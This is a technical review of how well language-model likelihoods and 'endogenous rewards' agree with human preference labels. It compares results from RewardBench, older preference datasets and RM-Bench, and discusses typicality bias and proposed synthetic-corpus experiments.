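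Foster and colleagues' theorem supports the same conclusion. When the total reward is between 0 and 1, the base model's guarantee does not depend on length. Li and colleagues allow a reward of up to 1 per token, so the total can reach T and the bound grows in proportion to T. Likelihood training therefore already has the linear dependence that Li and colleagues credit to reinforcement learning, provided the model class contains the data distribution. Rohatgi and colleagues show that likelihood training can get worse with length when the class is too small, but a reward computed from the resulting model inherits that model's errors.

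The theorem's assumption and its measure of success also use different objectives. The writers are assumed to maximise reward plus the entropy bonus, and on that objective a model Q falls short of them by exactly α × KL(Q ‖ P), which is at most 0.01 in the example above. The new model maximises reward alone, so it always gives the response that has the highest probability under the base model.

Reinforcement learning on the exact endogenous reward changes the model even if the base model is perfect. In the running example, where A, B and C have frequencies of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, it yields a model that always answers A. With α = 1, the average log-frequency of the model's responses rises from −0.898 to −0.511. The base model had no errors to correct, so the whole gain comes from concentrating on the most frequent response. The judges prefer B, and always answering A lowers the win rate against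 the data from 0.500 to 0.454.

When the model is imperfect, maximising likelihood can also select errors that training barely penalises. Suppose that the most frequent 200-token response to a prompt has a probability of e⁻¹⁶⁰, and that a worthless one has a probability of e⁻²¹⁰ in the data but e⁻¹⁵⁰ under the model. This error adds about e⁻¹⁵⁰ to the loss, too little to detect, and the base model would almost never generate the worthless response. But if the model's other probabilities are accurate, that response has the highest endogenous reward. The theorem allows for this case only because ε bounds the error on every token after every prefix. Here the errors average 0.3 per token, so ε is at least 0.3 and the linear bound is at least 120.

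Reinforcement learning on the endogenous reward did help in practice. Li and colleagues applied it to Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a base model for mathematics, with a small penalty for moving away from the starting model. The average score on five mathematics benchmarks rose from 33.0 to 38.8. In the example they print, the base model began writing computer code and failed, while the trained model gave a short, correct solution.

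Concentration alone could explain such a gain, even if training did not correct compounding errors, because a model's most likely response may be right more often than a random sample. Li and colleagues compared the trained model only with the original one and did not vary response length. Testing the theorem would require measuring the gain at several lengths and including a base model that concentrates on its most likely responses without further training.

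## Measured agreement between model likelihood and human choices

Published rates of agreement between language model likelihoods and preference labels range from about 23% to 95%. The rates vary more with the choice of pairs and score than with the choice of model.

### Eight Qwen models on RewardBench

Li made the most direct measurement of base models, testing four sizes of Qwen2.5, each in a base and an instruction-tuned version. The test used 5,120 pairs from RewardBench, a public collection of preferred and rejected responses for testing reward models. All eight models received the same plain prompts, and Li used the length-normalised score. The ranges in brackets are 95% intervals from resampling the scored pairs.

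| Parameters | Base: agreement rate | Base: mean margin | Instruction-tuned: agreement rate | Instruction-tuned: mean margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 61.5% (60.2–62.9) | 0.094 | 62.5% (61.2–63.8) | 0.118 |
| 1.5 billion | 66.5% (65.3–67.8) | 0.139 | 67.2% (65.8–68.5) | 0.159 |
| 3 billion | 69.3% (68.0–70.6) | 0.165 | 72.3% (71.1–73.5) | 0.267 |
| 7 billion | 72.6% (71.4–73.8) | 0.201 | 77.1% (75.9–78.2) | 0.350 |

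Larger models agree with human choices more often, and so do instruction-tuned ones. The effect of tuning is clear only at 3 and 7 billion parameters, because the intervals for the tuned and untuned versions overlap at the two smaller sizes. But both versions scored the same pairs, so comparing them pair by pair would be a more sensitive test than comparing their intervals.

The number of pairs is large enough. By Hoeffding's inequality, an error below ε with probability at least 1 − δ requires at most

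log(2/δ)/(2ε²) independent pairs

With 95% confidence, 185 pairs are enough to keep the error within 10 percentage points, 738 within 5 points and 4,612 within 2 points. For 5,120 pairs the bound is 1.9 points, and the resampling intervals are narrower. The bound covers only random sampling error, not errors from wrong labels or from using pairs that differ from those of interest.

Agreement varied widely among RewardBench's 23 subsets. It was high on code and lower on adversarial, refusal and safety pairs. The design of the pairs probably explains much of this. In the code subsets, the rejected response is a program with a bug. Most published programs work, so a good predictor of code should assign the bug a low probability. In many safety pairs, the preferred response is a polite refusal, which rarely follows a request in ordinary text.

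The 72.6% agreement rate on such pairs is therefore weak evidence of how often likelihood matches human choices between two sound answers to the same question. It also comes from one family of models, which share most of their training data and methods. The "base" label may also mislead, because developers now often add text written by instruction-tuned models to pretraining data and filter the rest for quality. Some of the agreement may therefore come from preferences already built into the corpus.

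### Pairs that people compared

Chen and colleagues had published much less favourable results in 2024. They tested 14 open models on 1,000 sampled examples from each of several preference datasets, using both the mean log-likelihood (length-normalised) and the sum. The table gives results for two base models, GPT-2 from 2019 and the much larger Mistral 7B from 2023.

| Pairs | Source of the preference | GPT-2, mean | GPT-2, sum | Mistral 7B, mean | Mistral 7B, sum |
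|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic helpfulness, test set | Crowdworkers | 49.9% | 46.0% | 52.9% | 45.8% |
| Alpaca Farm | Several annotators per pair | 50.2% | 40.2% | 53.2% | 40.6% |
| Stanford Human Preferences, test set | Reddit votes | 40.6% | 23.9% | 44.3% | 23.9% |
| Stanford Human Preferences, training set | Reddit votes | 56.9% | 35.2% | 57.7% | 35.3% |
| Synthetic Instruct GPT-J | Synthetic | 81.5% | 65.9% | 93.5% | 77.4% |

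On the first four sets of pairs, the sum did worse than chance. Chen and colleagues note that preferred responses are usually longer, which the sum penalises. On the Reddit test set, all 14 models had rates between 23.1% and 24.8% when scored by the sum. The models differ greatly in size and training, so this close agreement suggests that the score depends mostly on something they share, most likely the length of the responses.

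Taking the mean removed most of this handicap, but agreement remained low. On the pairs that crowdworkers and annotators had compared, Mistral 7B was about 3 points above chance, which is within the 4.3 points of error that Hoeffding's inequality allows for 1,000 pairs. Model size hardly mattered on these pairs either. Chen and colleagues also used UltraFeedback, in which GPT-4 had ranked four responses to each prompt. Mistral 7B reproduced the full ranking for 2.4% of prompts, while a random ranking would be correct 4.2% of the time if there were no ties.

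Further training made little difference. Zephyr 7B, which is Mistral 7B after fine-tuning and direct preference optimisation, reached 54.3% on Alpaca Farm, compared with 53.2% for its base model. Chen and colleagues also fine-tuned several base models on only the preferred responses and found no significant gain. This fits the formula for training on winners, since the ratio of two long responses' win rates is usually much smaller than the ratio of their initial frequencies.

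These models are all old now, but the experiment included a useful control. With the same scoring method, Mistral 7B's agreement with human choices ranged from 44.3% to 93.5% depending on the pairs.

### Benchmark tests of the endogenous reward

Li and colleagues, who derived the endogenous reward, report that it can outperform reward models trained on preference data. They computed it from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an instruction-tuned model, so these results do not show what a base model's likelihoods contain.

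They also used the variant of their score that gives later tokens less weight. On their main benchmark, RM-Bench, each token had 0.93 times the weight of the one before, down to a minimum of 0.03. In a response of 200 tokens, the first 49 carry three quarters of the total weight. On their other preference benchmarks, the factor was 0.95 with no minimum, so the first 20 tokens carry almost two thirds. The score therefore depends mainly on how a response begins, and it is much less sensitive to length than the sum.

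RM-Bench pairs correct responses with incorrect ones and varies how elaborate their styles are. In the easy pairs the correct response is more elaborate, in the normal pairs the styles match, and in the hard pairs the incorrect response is more elaborate. The first three scorers below use the same Qwen model. The last is Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, the best of the four trained reward models in the comparison. The figures are the percentages of pairs that each scorer ordered correctly.

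| Scorer | Easy | Normal | Hard | Average | Chat | Maths | Code | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Endogenous reward | 86.9 | 74.4 | 49.4 | 70.2 | 84.7 | 56.7 | 53.2 | 91.2 |
| "Yes" or "no" verdict on one response | 70.7 | 65.3 | 57.8 | 64.6 | 60.1 | 58.5 | 36.8 | 86.4 |
| Verdict on two responses | 70.3 | 62.3 | 51.7 | 61.4 | 55.1 | 50.8 | 50.6 | 80.4 |
| Trained reward model | 89.0 | 74.7 | 46.6 | 70.1 | 69.5 | 60.6 | 54.5 | 95.7 |

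The average weights the three difficulty levels equally, and the endogenous reward leads the trained model by only 0.1 points, with no error bars. Averaging over the four subjects instead gives the endogenous reward 71.5 and the trained model 70.1. The lead comes entirely from chat, since the trained model did better on maths, code and safety.

The hard pairs, in which style favoured the wrong response, matter more for the present question because they set familiar style against correctness. On these pairs, the endogenous reward, which is the score closest to likelihood, fell to chance, and the trained model was slightly below chance. The verdict on a single response, whose probability doesn't depend on how often people write that answer, was right 57.8% of the time.

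Li and colleagues also used Multifaceted-Bench, which covers thousands of different user preferences. The endogenous reward averaged 59.3%, ranging from 55.0% to 63.2% across the benchmark's five parts. The verdict on two responses averaged 56.9%, and the verdict on one averaged 47.7%. A fourth scorer, which rated each response from 1 to 10, averaged 34.4%. Guessing between two responses would average 50%, so a score this low suggests that the ratings often tied and that ties counted as errors. The score may therefore understate how well the rating method works.

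In a third test, Li and colleagues changed only the instruction in front of the prompt. The pairs came from four fields, each with its own preferred kind of answer. The reward ordered 76.9% of the academic pairs correctly with an instruction for the academic field, and 30.4% of the same pairs correctly with one for entertainment. They take this as evidence that the reward follows instructions. However, they used instructions published by the dataset's creators. If those instructions also produced the responses, the reward may only have measured which instruction each response came from. Liu and colleagues' contrasting prompts had the same weakness.

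### Why the studies disagree

These three studies share no combination of model, pairs and score, so their conclusions need not conflict. Changing the score from the sum to the mean raised Mistral 7B's agreement rate by 7 points on the crowdworkers' pairs and by 20 on the Reddit test set. Putting prompts into Qwen's chat format raised the agreement rate of Li's 3-billion-parameter instruction-tuned model from 72.3% to 77.2%, but changed no base model's rate by more than 0.7 points. The chat format also nearly doubled the mean margin of the two larger tuned models, so margins from different formats are not comparable. The source of the pairs made the largest difference, almost 50 points between the Reddit test set and the synthetic pairs.

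Older work on generated text suggests why agreement depends so much on which pairs are compared. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (Nik Khah and Bahreini, 2026) summarises findings from 2020 that human writing does not sit at the most probable end of a model's distribution and that the quality of generated text falls at both ends of the likelihood range. If quality rises with likelihood and then falls, no score that increases with likelihood can rank every pair correctly. Such a score will do well when one response is garbled, buggy or off the subject, because that response is improbable, but it will do badly when both responses are fluent and one is merely bland.

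Stiennon and colleagues (2020) tested how well a supervised model's log-probability predicted which of two summaries people would choose. It helped when the summaries were weaker, but did no better than chance when both were good summaries from models trained on human feedback. A reward model trained on comparisons was still useful for those pairs.

The single most probable output is at the far end of the range. Eikema and Aziz (2020) studied it in machine translation, where a model's most probable translation can be badly inadequate, sometimes even empty. They argued that the model's distribution as a whole was better than this suggests. The most probable translation had so little probability that one could infer almost nothing about the rest from it, and random samples matched the statistics of human translations more closely. One would expect this near the likelihood optimum, because good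 translations of a long sentence split their probability among many wordings, while an empty translation has only one form.

On this reading, Chen and colleagues mostly tested pairs of plausible answers, while RewardBench contains many pairs with a planted flaw. But Qwen2.5 7B is also a newer and better model than Mistral 7B, so part of the gap may be real progress. Running both models on both sets of pairs with both scores would settle the question and take little compute.

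### Judges who favour familiar text

Agreement can also arise because annotators favour familiar text, as research in cognitive psychology would predict. *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang et al., 2025) calls this typicality bias. The researchers tested for it on 6,874 pairs of responses from HelpSteer, a dataset of human ratings, by checking whether annotators preferred the response to which base models assigned a higher likelihood, even when both were equally correct.

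Annotators preferred the likelier response. Analytics Vidhya's summary of the paper reports that they chose it 17 to 19% "more often". If that means they chose it about 1.18 times as often as the other response, it won 54% of the comparisons. If it means a gap of 18 percentage points, the likelier response won 59%. According to The Decoder's *Verbalized Sampling is a simple prompt technique meant to make AI responses less boring*, annotators "almost always" picked the likelier answer, which is hard to reconcile with either figure.

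The paper models the effect by adding a term to the reward that annotators act on:

r(x, y) = r_true(x, y) + b log P₀(y | x)

r_true is the quality of the response, P₀ is the base model, and b is the strength of the bias. A positive b raises the agreement rate even if likelihood contains no information about quality. Suppose that in every pair one response is better by 1 and one is e times as likely as the other, and that the better response is also the likelier one in half of the pairs. With b = 0, a single judge chooses the likelier response 50% of the time. With b = 0.3, the judge chooses it with probability σ(1.3) = 0.786 when it is the better response and σ(−0.7) = 0.332 when it is the worse one. The agreement rate is then 55.9%, even though the likelier response is better in only half of the pairs. A bias of this size could therefore fully account for the agreement rates of 53 to 55%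 on the pairs that annotators compared.

Agreement that comes from a shared preference for familiar wording arguably counts as real, since the question is whether a model ranks answers as people do. Familiar text is also often easier to read, which most readers would count as a merit. The experiment cannot separate a preference for familiarity from a preference for quality, because equally correct responses can still differ in clarity or completeness, and base models may assign more probability to clear, complete answers. If they do, some of the measured "bias" is sound judgement about qualities other than correctness. But anyone who uses the agreement rate as evidence that likelihood tracks truth or usefulness has to subtract the part due to familiarity, and its exact size is unknown.

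*Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) points out that even a perfectly estimated reward would preserve the bias, so more comparisons would not remove it. Preference training then amplifies the bias. If responses are equally good, the regularised optimum is proportional to P₀ raised to the power 1 + b/β. With b = β, the running example's frequencies of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 become 0.783, 0.196 and 0.022.

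Many preference datasets now take their labels from models, whose choices can differ sharply from people's. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) reanalyses a study in which five language models and a person chose between product descriptions. The models chose GPT-4's descriptions 77% to 95% of the time, while the person chose them 36% of the time. Nik Khah and Bahreini cite work from 2024 in which model judges gave higher scores than human raters did to text that the models could easily predict. When a model supplied the labels, some of their agreement with likelihood may therefore be agreement between two models.

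The strength of this tendency varies between models. Nik Khah and Bahreini showed 200 pairs of short stories to each version of two 7-billion-parameter models, from the base model through fine-tuning and preference training. They measured the probability of choosing each story, averaged over both orders, and estimated how it changed with the story's predictability at a fixed length. The base version of OLMo-2 favored the more predictable story by about 2.3 percentage points on a typical pair, while the base version of the other model, Zephyr, showed no clear preference. Later training made the models' own stories more predictable but hardly changed their choices when asked which story was better. Because the experiment used only ten writing prompts, it cannot rule out that later training increased the preference for predictable stories by up to about 5 points on the pairs that differed most.

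### Why a rise with size leaves the limit unknown

Li's four base models improve steadily from 61.5% to 72.6%, and it is tempting to conclude that a perfect model would agree with the labels almost always. The data don't support that. Suppose that the agreement rate approaches a limit L as the number of parameters N (in billions) grows, with a gap that shrinks as a power of N:

agreement rate = L − cN⁻ᵏ

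With L = 100%, c = 0.353 and k = 0.129, this curve passes within 0.2 points of all four rates. With L = 80%, c = 0.150 and k = 0.345, it passes within 0.6 points, still well inside the sampling error. At 70 billion parameters, the first curve predicts 79.6% and the second 76.5%. Testing a larger model could distinguish these two curves, but many other curves also fit the four rates, including some that rise and then fall.

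Agreement could fall, as in the earlier example where the rate dropped from 1 to 2/3 at the optimum. Small models might first learn grammar, relevance and common facts, which are both frequent in text and preferred by judges, and only later learn writers' habits that judges dislike. The average over RewardBench could also keep rising while agreement on some subsets falls.

Model size is a poor measure of how close a model is to the optimum. None of these studies reports a model's pretraining loss beside its agreement rate, and on real text even the loss would not show how far it is above its minimum. The studies also do not test agreement in probability, which would require comparing the model's margins with the share of judges who chose each response. Alpaca Farm has several votes per pair, which would allow a crude version of that test.

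A synthetic corpus would remove these obstacles. An experimenter could give every prompt a set of possible responses, assign each response a value, and let simulated judges choose between responses by a Bradley–Terry model with those values as scores. Each response's log-frequency in the corpus would equal its value plus a remainder that the experimenter controls. The experimenter would then know the exact entropy and the exact agreement rate at the optimum before training a model.

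For example, the earlier case of an independent remainder with the same spread as value would give 75% agreement. If each unit of value also lowered the log-frequency by two units, as when good answers take more effort to write, agreement would fall to 25%. One would train models of several sizes on both corpora and plot their agreement rates against their excess loss. As excess loss falls, agreement with the judges should approach 75% on the first corpus and decline toward 25% on the second. Any rise on the second corpus would have to come from something other than the frequencies, such as the network's built-in bias toward simple patterns.

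An experimenter could use the same set-up to test other claims with little extra work. Adding b log P to the judges' scores would show how much agreement a known typicality bias produces. Spreading some meanings over several wordings, or making better responses longer, would separate the effects of the sum and the mean. If responses follow rules that hold across prompts, the experimenter could withhold some prompts from training and measure agreement on those, where the loss does not determine the answer.

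One could partly check agreement on real text without training a model. For questions with short answers, this would involve searching an open pretraining corpus, counting how often each answer follows the question, and asking judges to compare the answers. The counts and judgments together would estimate the agreement rate at the optimum, but only for questions that appear often enough in the corpus.
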